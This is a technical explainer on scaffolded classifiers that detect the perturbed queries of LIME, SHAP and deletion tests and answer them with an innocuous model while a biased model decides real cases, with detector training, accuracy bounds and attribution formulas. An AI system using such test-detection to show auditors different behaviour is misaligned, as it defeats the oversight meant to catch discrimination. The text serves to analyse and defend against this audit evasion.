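# Classifiers that recognise perturbed inputs and so fool LIME, SHAP and deletion tests

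## Explanations by perturbation and the audits that use them

LIME, SHAP and deletion tests are used to find which features of a case drove a machine-learning model's output. Each method changes an input, runs the model on the changed version and records how the output changes. Auditors value these methods because they don't require reading the model's code. But without that check, a dishonest owner can add a component that recognises the changed inputs and sends them to a harmless model, while a discriminatory model still makes the decisions about real people. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built such classifiers in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* and called the method scaffolding.

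### The owner and the auditor

Suppose a lender uses a model to decide on credit applications, and a regulator suspects that the model discriminates by gender. The lender regards the model as a trade secret and will not hand over the code, but it lets the regulator submit real or invented applications and see the decisions. This is called black-box access. Suppliers to courts have also kept their models closed. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that Northpointe, the company behind a widely used risk score for criminal defendants, did not publicly disclose its calculations and described them as proprietary. ProPublica's complaint was about secrecy and racial disparity, and it did not accuse the company of disguising its model.

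Slack and colleagues consider an owner who wants to deploy a biased model for decisions such as bail, parole or credit, and who first needs the approval of customers or regulators. The owner has a sample of real records, which stands in for the input distribution, meaning the pattern of feature values and their combinations among the real cases on which the model will run. Nobody has that distribution in full. The owner also needs a fair idea of which explanation tool the auditor will use, because the method for hiding the bias has to fit the inputs that the tool produces. LIME and SHAP are public packages with default settings, so this is easy to guess.

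The auditor chooses inputs and receives outputs. She cannot see the code, the training data, or whether the model has more than one part. She wants to know whether the model relies on a sensitive feature, that is, whether it decides real cases using something like race or gender that it should not use. If she finds that it does, she refuses approval. An owner who wants to keep the biased decisions on real applicants therefore has to bring the sensitive feature's attribution, the number an explainer assigns to the feature's contribution to a prediction, close to zero.

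A model that ignores race can still have a discriminatory effect through features that correlate with race, as Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) point out in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*. An audit of whether a model relies on race would therefore not settle whether its effects are discriminatory, even if the model's owner were honest.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). A complex model may be too irregular to summarise simply as a whole, but a linear formula may approximate it well near a particular case. LIME explains the decision on an applicant *x* in four steps.

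1. It makes a large number of perturbed inputs, which are artificial variants of *x*. For tabular data it normalises the record and adds random noise from a normal distribution to each feature independently. For text it removes words, and for images it greys out patches.
2. It runs the model on every perturbed input and stores the outputs.
3. It gives each perturbed input a weight that shrinks with its distance from *x*.
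4. It fits a linear model to the stored outputs, with these weights, and reports the coefficients as attributions.

Write *h* for the model under examination, *z* for a perturbed input and *g* for the linear explanation. LIME then looks for the *g* that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(h(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The squared bracket is the error of the explanation on one perturbed input. The weight π multiplies this error, where *D* is a distance and σ sets how wide a neighbourhood counts as close. The last term, Ω, penalises complicated explanations; Ribeiro and colleagues cap the number of features that *g* may use. For text and images, *g* takes as input a list of which words or patches remain. With 5,000 perturbed inputs, a laptop explained one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds.

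Such a tool appeals to an auditor because it can reveal faults that a classifier's accuracy does not, as one of their examples shows. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" reached 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. LIME traced one of its predictions to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

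However, every term of the sum contains an output on a perturbed input, and none includes the model's outputs on other real applicants. LIME's own quality measure does not help, since Ribeiro and colleagues propose to estimate an explanation's faithfulness on the same perturbed sample. If a model follows a simple rule on perturbed inputs and a different one on applicants, LIME can return an explanation that fits the first rule very well but is wrong about applicants.

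### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It applies a rule from cooperative game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. In SHAP, the players are the features of a case and the payoff is the model's output.

A coalition *S* is a set of features that SHAP treats as present, with the values they have in *x*. The other features count as absent. Most models cannot run on a record with gaps, so SHAP fills the absent features with values from a background sample, a set of reference records *B*, and averages the outputs:

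$$v(S)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}h\bigl(x_S,\,b_{\bar S}\bigr).$$

With *d* features in all, collected in the set *N*, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, explain the fraction as a probability. If the features arrive one after another in random order, it is the chance that exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*. The attribution is then the average change in output at the moment when feature *i* arrives. Because the changes along any one order lead from the empty coalition to the full record, the attributions always add up to the prediction minus the average over the background sample:

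$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i=h(x)-v(\varnothing).$$

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy.

Suppose the lender's model approves every man (output 1) and refuses every woman (output 0), and the background sample contains 69 men and 31 women. The average output is 0.69. For a female applicant, adding gender to any coalition lowers the payoff from 0.69 to 0, and no other feature changes it. SHAP therefore gives gender an attribution of −0.69 and every other feature 0. This exposes the discrimination completely when the model behaves the same way for all inputs.

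Attribution is less straightforward when features interact. Sarpong and Commey take a model that multiplies two features, *h* = *x*₁*x*₂, and a case where both equal 1. Against a reference record of (0, 0), each feature receives one half, since neither has any effect without the other. Against a reference of (1, 0), the second feature receives all the credit. Both answers are correct relative to their references. If the two features always match in real data, the calculation against (0, 0) still requires the model's output at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. Such inputs are off-distribution, meaning very unlikely under the input distribution.

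Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP values would avoid unrealistic perturbed inputs. It takes the model's expected output given the present features, so the absent features take values consistent with the present ones. To make the computation manageable, Lundberg and Lee assume that the features are independent, which allows absent features to be filled in from a background sample. KernelSHAP does this by default.

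KernelSHAP is the version of SHAP that works on any model. The exact formula needs the payoff of every coalition: 128 of them for seven features, and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. KernelSHAP samples coalitions instead and fits a weighted linear regression to their payoffs, much as LIME does, but with the weight

$$\pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

Lundberg and Lee proved that regression over all coalitions with this weight returns the exact Shapley values. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so KernelSHAP constrains the regression to fit both exactly. Together, these two constraints amount to local accuracy.

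The weight depends little on how close an input is to the applicant. With seven features, a coalition that keeps one of her values gets the same weight as a coalition that keeps six (1/7 each), and ten times the weight of a coalition that keeps three or four. Leaving the two constraints aside, half of the total weight falls on inputs that keep three or fewer of her values.

### The deletion test

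An auditor can test a ranking of features by removing the features. Samek and colleagues did this with blocks of image pixels in 2016. The version now in common use comes from *RISE* (2018), in which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko argued that removing the cause of a decision should force the model to change it. Their deletion test replaces an image's pixels with a constant value, starting with those ranked most important, and records the model's probability for the class it first predicted, at the start and after each step. The probabilities are plotted as a curve against the fraction of pixels removed. A good ranking makes the curve drop early, so a small area under the curve (AUC) is evidence for the ranking. Hama and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.27 on a photograph of an albatross, and read it as meaning that about 27% of the pixels have to be removed before the classifier no longer recognises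 the bird.

For tabular data, the test switches features one at a time from their values in *x* to those of a baseline record. With the lender that approves only men, suppose *x* is the record of an approved man, the baseline is a woman's record, and each has seven features. The area is about 0.07 if the ranking puts gender first, because the output falls from 1 to 0 at the first step, and about 0.93 if it puts gender last, because the output stays at 1 until the seventh step. An explanation that understates the importance of gender would therefore fail badly, provided that the model treats partly replaced records as it treats real ones.

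Researchers had already commented on that proviso without considering fraud. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that replacement can introduce false evidence. When they built up an image on a plain canvas, an oval region could be mistaken for a balloon. Hama and colleagues report that Gomez and others criticised these tests for using images unlike the classifier's training data. Hama and colleagues add that the choice of baseline affects the result, and that zero, for instance, would be a poor baseline for blood sugar.

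### The scaffolded classifier

All of these procedures assume that *h* is a single model with one way of deciding. Slack and colleagues replace it with a combination of two, the scaffolded classifier *e*:

$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x)&\text{if the detector judges } x \text{ to be real}\\[2pt]\psi(x)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The biased model *f* relies on the sensitive feature. In the experiments it uses nothing else, so a defendant's race or an applicant's gender alone determines the decision. The innocuous model ψ uses only features unrelated to the sensitive one. The detector is an ordinary classifier that the owner trains to separate real records from perturbed copies.

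In the original paper, the condition is membership in the input distribution, which no owner can check exactly. A working version uses a detector instead, and the detector can make two kinds of error. In a miss, it classifies a perturbed input as real, and the biased model's output goes into the explanation. In a false alarm, it classifies a real applicant's data as perturbed, and the innocuous model's output determines her case. False alarms can lower fidelity, the share of real cases on which *e* gives the same decision as *f*.

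### The Volkswagen defeat device

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-like Deception*, compare the attack to the Volkswagen emissions fraud, which the U.S. Department of Justice describes in a January 2017 press release, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Regulators test cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers in a laboratory, using standard, published driving cycles. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised those cycles and switched the car to a mode that met the American limit for nitrogen oxides, while on the road it ran in another mode and emitted up to 40 times the limit. The fraud involved about 590,000 vehicles, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

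The road mode corresponds closely to *f*, the laboratory mode to ψ, and the recognition software to the detector. The owner's motive is also the same, since Volkswagen's engineers had concluded that they could not build an engine that met the standard and would sell.

Volkswagen's software and the scaffolded classifier detect tests from different signals. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used steering-wheel position, speed, engine running time and barometric pressure, which are circumstances of the test. A lender could try something similar by recognising the regulator's account or an unusual burst of queries. The scaffolded classifier's detector uses only the submitted record, so hiding her identity would not help a regulator avoid detection.

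Researchers at West Virginia University began to expose Volkswagen's scheme in 2014, when they published measurements of the same cars on the road and on the dynamometer. They did not need the company's cooperation to compare the two. The regulator in the lending case cannot make a similar independent check as long as the lender's query interface is her only source of decisions.

### Three datasets

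Most experiments on the attack use the three datasets that Slack and colleagues chose.

| Dataset | Cases | Features | Sensitive feature | Outcome to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 defendants | 7 | race (51.4% African-American) | high or low risk of reoffending |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 US communities | 100 | white share of the population | violent crime above or below the median |
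| German Credit | 1,000 loan applicants | 25 | gender (69% men) | good or bad credit risk |

The feature counts are those of Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja; other versions of the files have more or fewer columns.

COMPAS is Northpointe's risk score, and the name also refers to the records that ProPublica's reporters gathered to examine it. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what happened over the following two years. In the scaffolding experiments, researchers build their own models on these records rather than querying Northpointe's product. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had mistakenly applied a two-year cutoff to defendants who did not reoffend but not to those who did. This error is serious for studies of reoffending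 rates, but it matters less here because a biased model that decides by race alone does not use the recorded outcome.

Each case in UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009) is a place, described with data from the 1990 census, a 1990 survey of police forces and FBI crime figures for 1995. The sensitive feature is the white share of the population, which ranges from 2.68% to 99.63%, so it is continuous and describes a town's residents as a group. German Credit is closest to the lender in the example, with each applicant's account details, credit history, employment and loan purpose. It is also small. Slack and colleagues held back a tenth of each dataset for testing, so the German Credit test set has only 100 applicants, and each one shifts a result by one percentage point.

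## How a classifier can tell a perturbed input from a real one

A scaffolded classifier works only as well as its detector separates real inputs from perturbed ones. If the detector guessed at random, half of the auditor's queries would reach the biased model and half of the real applicants would get the innocuous one. On tabular data a detector can do much better, because LIME and SHAP change features without regard to how they occur together in real records.

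### Impossible values in LIME queries

LIME adds noise to features rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. If ages in the lender's records have a standard deviation of 12 years, a noise value of 0.3 changes an applicant's age from 25 to 28.6. If the lender records ages in whole years, no real record contains that age, so the detector can recognise the query from this value alone. Noise can also push a count below zero, for example by changing a defendant's number of prior convictions from 0 to −2.

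Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) mention fractional ages in a footnote to *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*. They believe such values partly explain why Slack and colleagues deceived LIME more thoroughly than SHAP, but they offer this as an opinion, not a measured result.

An auditor could round the ages, but the noise would still weaken the links between features. If two rescaled features have a correlation of 0.9 across real applicants, independent noise doubles the variance of each but leaves their covariance unchanged, so the correlation among the perturbed copies falls to 0.45. Some links are also exact. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja point out that several features in Communities and Crime, such as the white share and the Asian share, are shares of the same population and have to add up to 1. Adding separate noise to each share will almost always break the sum. All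 100 features of that dataset are percentages or averages, so a classifier can probably learn less there from whether values are whole numbers than from these broken links.

Slack and colleagues perturbed the COMPAS records as LIME does and pooled the copies with the originals. They then plotted the pooled data in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. The copies and the originals had clearly different distributions. Saito, Capel and colleagues (2020), in *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, drew a similar plot from the numerical features of COMPAS. LIME's samples formed a compact cluster, about equally wide in both directions, as expected of normally distributed noise, while the real records stretched out into a long tail.

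Perturbed inputs are probably easier to detect than these plots suggest, because a detector can use every feature. For example, a fractional age is obvious in the record but would be invisible in a two-dimensional plot.

### Implausible combinations in SHAP queries

SHAP takes its replacement values from a background sample, so each value is usually ordinary by itself, and a detector has to look at combinations of values. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja give the example of a dataset with two features, house size and price. To explain the prediction for a large house, SHAP treats the price as absent and fills in prices from other houses, many of them small. This produces large houses with low prices, which are rare or missing in real data.

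Some combinations of feature values are impossible, not just rare. In the French motor-insurance records that Xin and colleagues use, a driver's age and the years since they got their licence have a correlation of 0.92. If SHAP combined a 19-year-old's age with a pensioner's licence history, it would produce a driver who got their licence before they were born.

The choice of background sample can make perturbed inputs easier to recognise. To save computation, users often replace the full set of reference records with a few cluster centres. The k-means algorithm groups similar records, and the average of each group stands for all its members. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja note that such an average may not be a valid record. A perturbed input may then combine an applicant's values with those of a person who could not exist.

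Many SHAP queries look like real inputs. If SHAP replaces the price of a large house with the price of another large house, the new record is as plausible as the old one. The same is true if the replaced feature is unrelated to the others, or if the background value equals the original. A detector that sees only the submitted record cannot tell these queries from real inputs.

### Training the detector

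The owner already has real records to train the detector on, and can make as many perturbed ones as needed by applying the explainer's published procedure to those real records. The owner can do this without seeing an auditor's queries.

Slack and colleagues trained a separate detector for each explainer. They made the altered copies using noise with a standard deviation of 1 for LIME and a background sample of ten cluster centres for SHAP. They labelled the original records as real and the altered copies as off-distribution, except for copies identical to a record already in the data. This exception makes sense for the owner, because a detector that learned to reject such a copy would also send a real applicant with the same values to the innocuous model.

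They then trained a random forest of 100 decision trees on the labelled records. A decision tree tests one feature at a time. For example, it might test whether a house is larger than 200 square metres and then whether it costs less than a certain amount. These two tests pick out large, cheap houses, a group that contains many perturbed inputs and few real ones. A tree can also handle fractional ages by placing one threshold just below 25 and another just above it. Almost every record between them belongs to a real 25-year-old. The forest combines the predictions of all its trees.

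An ordinary classifier is enough because it only has to learn how real records differ from the output of one known perturbation procedure. The formula for the scaffolded classifier depends on whether an input belongs to the input distribution, but the detector doesn't have to estimate that distribution, which would be very hard with 100 features and 1,994 communities.

The forest returns a probability that an input is real, and the owner chooses the cutoff. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja measured how this choice affects real COMPAS defendants. At the usual cutoff of 0.5, the detector trained against LIME mistook 1.8% of them for perturbed inputs, and the detector trained against SHAP mistook 20.2%. With a cutoff of 0.3 the figures were 0% and 11.7%, and with 0.7 they were 4.7% and 29.5%. These results are for an innocuous model that uses one feature, and with two features they changed by less than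 three percentage points. A low cutoff lets the owner apply the biased model to more real people, but it also sends more perturbed inputs to that model, so the auditor may see the bias.

### The best accuracy any detector can reach

More data or a better learning algorithm will improve a detector only up to a point, because some perturbed inputs look exactly like real ones. Total variation distance (TV) measures how much room there is. Let *P* be the distribution of real inputs and *Q* the distribution of perturbed ones. For any set *A* of possible records, *P*(*A*) is the share of real inputs that fall in the set and *Q*(*A*) the share of perturbed inputs that do. TV is the largest difference between these shares that any set can produce:

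$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_{A}\,\bigl[P(A)-Q(A)\bigr]=\tfrac12\sum_{x}\bigl|P(x)-Q(x)\bigr|.$$

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. (For continuous features, an integral replaces the sum.)

Every detector amounts to a choice of *A*, the set of records that it accepts as real. If real and perturbed inputs are equally common, its accuracy is

$$\tfrac12P(A)+\tfrac12\bigl[1-Q(A)\bigr]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\bigl[P(A)-Q(A)\bigr]\le\frac{1+\mathrm{TV}}{2}.$$

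The best detector accepts exactly those records that are more likely under *P* than under *Q*. Its miss rate and false-alarm rate add up to 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between *P* and *Q*, and no detector can achieve a lower sum.

Suppose 45% of real houses are large and expensive, 45% are small and cheap, and the two mismatched types make up 5% each. If SHAP draws size and price independently, each of the four types makes up 25% of the perturbed inputs. The best detector accepts the matched types as real. These types make up 90% of the real houses and 50% of the perturbed ones, so TV is 0.4 and the best possible accuracy is 0.7. Half of the perturbed houses are accepted as real, and further training can't lower that share without rejecting more real houses.

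If a feature takes only whole numbers, the continuous noise LIME adds has zero probability of producing another whole number. The distributions of real and perturbed inputs therefore do not overlap, and the total variation distance (TV) between them is 1, the maximum.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, rebuilt the attack on the same three datasets and measured the balanced accuracy of its detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of real inputs that a detector recognises as real and the share of perturbed inputs that it recognises as perturbed. Because the two shares count equally, the limit of (1 + TV)/2 applies however many of each kind the test contains. So if a detector has balanced accuracy *a*, TV is at least 2*a* − 1. The last column of the table is calculated from their results and does not appear in the paper.

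| Queries | Dataset | Balanced accuracy | Implied TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | all three | 0.99 | at least 0.98 |
| SHAP | COMPAS | 0.82 | at least 0.64 |
| SHAP | German Credit | 0.71 | at least 0.42 |
| SHAP | Communities and Crime | 0.85 | at least 0.70 |

The accuracies had standard deviations of 0.02 or less over ten repeat runs, so the gap between LIME and SHAP is not due to chance. Carmichael and Scheirer observe that detectors are harder to train when the perturbed inputs are closer to the real data. Several proposed defences therefore try to make an explainer's queries more realistic.

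The TV values are lower bounds. A random forest reaches 0.71 on German Credit, so an owner can do at least that well, and a different classifier might do better. One successful detector is enough to show that an auditor's queries are recognisable, but she can't infer from a failed one that they are safe. The values also cover only detectors that judge each record separately. An explainer sends hundreds or thousands of variants of the same applicant, and an owner who compared them would have more evidence than any single record contains.

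The owner doesn't need a perfect detector. Slack and colleagues found that the attack on SHAP starts to take effect while detection is still quite inaccurate.

### Why many weak correlations are enough

House size and price are closely linked. Xin and colleagues used simulated data to test whether the attack would also work when features are only loosely linked. They generated six normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.3 between every pair, so weak that they could hardly see it in a scatter plot. The outcome was the sum of the first five features plus noise, and the sixth had no effect.

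A neural network was trained to separate the real records from artificial ones, in which each feature was drawn independently from its observed values. The artificial records contained only values that also occur in the real data, so the network could not identify them by a value such as a fractional age and had to use the relationships between features.

A detector can recognise artificial records even when no single pair of values looks odd, because weak evidence from many pairs adds up. If one feature of a real record is high, each of the others is slightly more likely to be high as well. The sum of six features with variance 1 has a variance of 6 if they are independent, as in the artificial records, and 15 if their correlations are 0.3, as in the real ones. About 20% of real records then have a sum above 5 or below −5, compared with 4% of artificial ones.

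Perturbed inputs become easier to distinguish from real ones as the number of features grows. For normally distributed features with pairwise correlations of 0.3, the TV between real records and independently drawn ones is about 0.10 for two features, 0.29 for six and 0.88 for a hundred. The best possible accuracies are therefore about 55%, 65% and 94%. If a dataset has many columns, an owner can detect perturbed inputs accurately even when no two columns are closely related.

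Xin and colleagues used their detector to manipulate partial dependence plots, which show a model's average output as one feature takes different values. They tried to make the first feature look irrelevant and the sixth, which was useless, look important. On held-back data, the manipulated model kept 92.09% of the original predictions on average, and the plots came close to the intended lines. They attribute the remaining curvature to classification errors near a feature's mean, where an altered value fits in with almost any record.

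They conclude that an accumulation of weak correlations is sufficient for the attack. Their result supports this for partial dependence plots, but the detector cannot have been accurate. With a TV of 0.29, any detector that accepts 92% of real records must also accept at least 63% of the independently drawn ones. The manipulation still succeeded because the model's outputs were numbers without fixed limits, so extreme outputs on the minority of inputs recognised as perturbed could pull the average to the desired level. A lender's model that can only approve or refuse is much less able to compensate for the perturbed inputs it misses. To hide a bias from SHAP in the same way, its owner would need stronger correlations than these, or many more features.

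## What LIME and SHAP report when the model switches its behaviour

Slack and colleagues measured what LIME and SHAP report about a scaffolded classifier but gave no formulas for it. The formulas below follow from the definitions of the two explainers. They explain why the attack can remove race completely from a LIME explanation but often leaves it a small share of a SHAP explanation.

### LIME mixes the two models

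LIME fits a linear model to the outputs on the perturbed inputs *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ. Once those inputs, their weights and the features are fixed, each attribution is a weighted sum of the outputs:

$$\beta_j(h)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_{ij}\,h(z_i).$$

The numbers *c* depend only on where the perturbed inputs lie and how far they are from the applicant, not on the model, so the attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their attributions. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) prove this in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* for the default version of LIME, in the limit of many perturbed inputs and without LIME's usual penalty on large coefficients. The penalty changes the numbers *c* but not the form of the sum. The default version also sorts each feature's values into four ranges, a step that Slack and colleagues switched off, but the argument from least squares holds with or without it. The argument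 fails if LIME first uses the model's outputs to select a few features, because LIME may select different features for different models.

For a scaffolded classifier, the output is *f*(*z*ᵢ) if the detector misses the input and ψ(*z*ᵢ) if it does not. Therefore

$$\beta_j(e)=\beta_j(\psi)+\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{misses}}c_{ij}\,\bigl[f(z_i)-\psi(z_i)\bigr].$$

If the detector misses a share *m* of the perturbed inputs at random, the sum on the right is on average *m* times what it would be over all inputs. This gives the mixing formula:

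$$\beta_j(e)\approx m\,\beta_j(f)+(1-m)\,\beta_j(\psi).$$

Slack and colleagues report LIME's attributions for one COMPAS defendant. They added a synthetic feature to the data, a random 0 or 1 unrelated to race, and their innocuous model returned that feature's value. For the biased model alone, race had an attribution of −0.42 and the synthetic feature 0.0. After the attack, race had 0.0 and the synthetic feature 0.42. Their detector made almost no errors on LIME's queries, so the attributions after the attack are close to the *m* = 0 case, and the formula gives the attributions for other values of *m*.

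| Share missed (*m*) | Size for race | Size for synthetic feature | Rank of race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0 | first |
| 0.6 | 0.252 | 0.168 | first |
| 0.45 | 0.189 | 0.231 | second |
| 0.2 | 0.084 | 0.336 | second |
| 0.05 | 0.021 | 0.399 | second |

Race stops ranking first as soon as *m* falls below one half, so even a poor detector, one that lets 45% of the queries through to the biased model, can keep race out of first place.

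An auditor who looks only at ranks would treat *m* = 0.45 and *m* = 0.05 as the same result, although the sizes of the attributions are very different. At 0.45, race has more than four fifths of the weight of the top feature, which no auditor should accept from a model that supposedly ignores race. Even the −0.084 at *m* = 0.2 is far too large to be an accident. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, apart from sampling noise, LIME assigns an attribution of zero to any feature the model does not use, and with 5,000 perturbed inputs that noise is roughly 0.01. Published success rates for the attack mostly count how often the sensitive feature ranks first, so they include cases in which the sizes would still have revealed that the model uses it.

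Garreau and von Luxburg also prove that a small change to a model changes LIME's attributions only slightly, but they measure the change to the model by the largest difference between the two versions on any input. Their guarantee doesn't protect the auditor, because *e* can agree with *f* on every real defendant and still differ from it by 1, the maximum, on perturbed inputs.

In practice, a detector is most likely to miss the perturbed inputs that look most real, so misses are not random. In the exact sum, a miss has an effect only if the two models disagree on that input, and the effect is large if LIME also gives the input a high weight. If misses are concentrated near the applicant, where LIME's weights are highest, race will receive more than the plain share *m* suggests.

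The threshold of one half also depends on the innocuous model. In general, race ranks first when *m* exceeds *b*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the size of race's attribution under *f* and *b* is the size of the largest attribution under ψ. In a second version of the attack, Slack and colleagues used an innocuous model that computed the exclusive or (XOR) of two synthetic features, returning 1 if they differed and 0 if they matched. A linear model fits XOR badly because raising one feature from 0 to 1 raises the output if the other is 0 and lowers it if the other is 1, so the effects nearly cancel across LIME's perturbed inputs. This makes *b* small, and a few misses are then enough to put race first. An owner who wants to deceive LIME is therefore safer with a simple innocuous model than with a complicated one.

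### SHAP leaves a remainder

SHAP differs from LIME in one respect that matters here. Local accuracy ties its attributions to the real prediction, which the biased model makes.

Suppose the detector is perfect, and recall that *v*(*S*) is the payoff of a coalition *S* of features that keep the applicant's values. Every coalition except the full one produces perturbed inputs, which ψ answers. The full coalition *N* is the applicant's own record, which *f* answers. The payoffs for the scaffolded classifier are therefore

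$$v_e(S)=v_\psi(S)\ \text{ for } S\neq N,\qquad v_e(N)=f(x)=v_\psi(N)+\bigl[f(x)-\psi(x)\bigr].$$

So *v*ₑ is the payoff function of the innocuous model plus a bonus of *f*(*x*) − ψ(*x*), which only the full coalition earns. Shapley values are sums of differences in payoff, so the attributions for the two parts can be worked out separately and added. A feature earns the bonus only when it arrives last and completes the record. In a random order, each of the *d* features arrives last with probability 1/*d*. Hence

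$$\phi_i(e)=\phi_i(\psi)+\frac{f(x)-\psi(x)}{d}.$$

When the two models give the same output for an applicant, the second term is zero and SHAP returns exactly the explanation of the innocuous model. When their outputs differ, SHAP divides the difference equally among all features, including any that neither model uses.

A small example shows both outcomes. Each person has three features, each with the value 1 or 2: race, a harmless feature *u* and a third feature that neither model uses. The background sample is a single record of zeros, so any query containing a zero is recognisably artificial. The biased model returns 1 if race is 1 and 0 otherwise. The innocuous model returns 1 if *u* is 1 and 0 otherwise.

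For the person (1, 1, 1), both models return 1. SHAP attributes 1 to *u* and 0 to race and the third feature, although race alone determined the decision. The person (1, 2, 1) has the same race and gets the same decision, but the innocuous model would have returned 0. The output is 1 for her complete record and 0 for every query that replaces any of her values, so SHAP attributes one third to each feature. For both people, a correct explanation would attribute 1 to race and 0 to the other two features.

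SHAP's odd attributions for the second person don't prove fraud. A model that applied the same rule to every input, returning 1 only if none of the three values was zero, would produce the same outputs on all of SHAP's queries about her, and so the same attributions. A deletion test on her wouldn't settle the question either, because the output would fall from 1 to 0 whichever feature the test removed first.

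The innocuous model ignores race, so with perfect detection race receives only the remainder. For a model with outputs of 0 and 1, that is at most 1/8 on COMPAS with one synthetic feature added, 0.04 on German Credit and 0.01 on Communities and Crime. Without the attack, SHAP would give race about 0.5 if the biased model returns 1 for half of the background sample. The remainder is consistent with the SHAP explanations that Slack and colleagues plot for one COMPAS defendant before and after the attack. They comment that the attack hid race considerably but, unlike the attack on LIME, did not remove it completely. LIME has no remainder to distribute because no rule ties its attributions to the applicant's actual prediction.

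The formula changes slightly if the background sample contains real people's records. For the empty coalition, SHAP then evaluates complete real records, which a perfect detector sends to the biased model. The remainder becomes the difference between the models on the applicant minus their average difference on the background sample, with the result again divided by *d*. Slack and colleagues' experiments used cluster centres as the background. These are averages rather than real records, so the simpler formula applies.

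### Why two harmless features hide race less well from SHAP

Slack and colleagues found that the attack on SHAP removed race from first place less often when the innocuous model used two synthetic features instead of one. They attributed this to local accuracy, which in their view spreads credit over several features when no single one is most informative. Their explanation combines two effects, which we can separate using the formulas.

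To do so, the SHAP formula has to allow for misses. If the detector misses a random share *m* of the perturbed inputs, the same argument gives

$$\phi_i(e)\approx m\,\phi_i(f)+(1-m)\left[\phi_i(\psi)+\frac{f(x)-\psi(x)}{d}\right].$$

Suppose each model returns 1 for half of the background sample. If the innocuous model uses a single synthetic feature, that feature's attribution has magnitude 0.5. If it uses the XOR of two synthetic features, neither has any average effect without the other, so they split the attribution equally, with magnitude 0.25 each. The largest harmless attribution is then half what it is with one feature, so fewer missed perturbed inputs are enough for race to overtake it.

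The remainder can move race further up the ranking. If the biased model returns 1 and the innocuous model returns 0, the harmless features have negative attributions and the remainder is positive, so it reduces the size of their attributions and increases the size of race's. The next table gives the share of misses above which race ranks first. Its feature counts include synthetic features.

| Dataset | Synthetic features | Models agree on the case | Models disagree |
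|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (8 features) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| COMPAS (9 features) | 2 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Communities and Crime (101) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Communities and Crime (102) | 2 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

On COMPAS, both effects matter. When the models disagree on a defendant, one miss in twenty is enough for race to rank first. On Communities and Crime, the remainder is too small to change the thresholds much, and nearly all of the drop comes from the split between the two synthetic features. Slack and colleagues' explanation therefore holds for both datasets, but on Communities and Crime it must depend mainly on misses, since a remainder of 0.01 cannot lift race above features with 0.24.

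These thresholds assume random misses, but the detector's misses on SHAP queries can reveal more than random ones would. If it misses the two of the seven artificial queries for the earlier person (1, 2, 1) that keep race and one other value, the biased model returns 1 for both. SHAP then gives race two thirds and the other two features one sixth each, whereas the formula for random misses with *m* = 2/7 would give race only 0.52. An owner should worry most about queries that keep most of a person's values, because the detector is most likely to mistake those for real data.

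### False alarms and the price of concealment

In the lending example, a false alarm can get a woman approved or a man refused. A false alarm lowers fidelity only if the two models disagree on the case. If *a* is the false-alarm rate and *q* the share of false alarms on which they disagree, then

$$\text{fidelity}=1-a\,q.$$

A synthetic feature of random zeros and ones agrees with the biased model half of the time by chance, so *q* is about one half. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja measured a false-alarm rate of 20.2% for SHAP on COMPAS, which implies a fidelity of about 90%. Slack and colleagues measured 91% in their own version.

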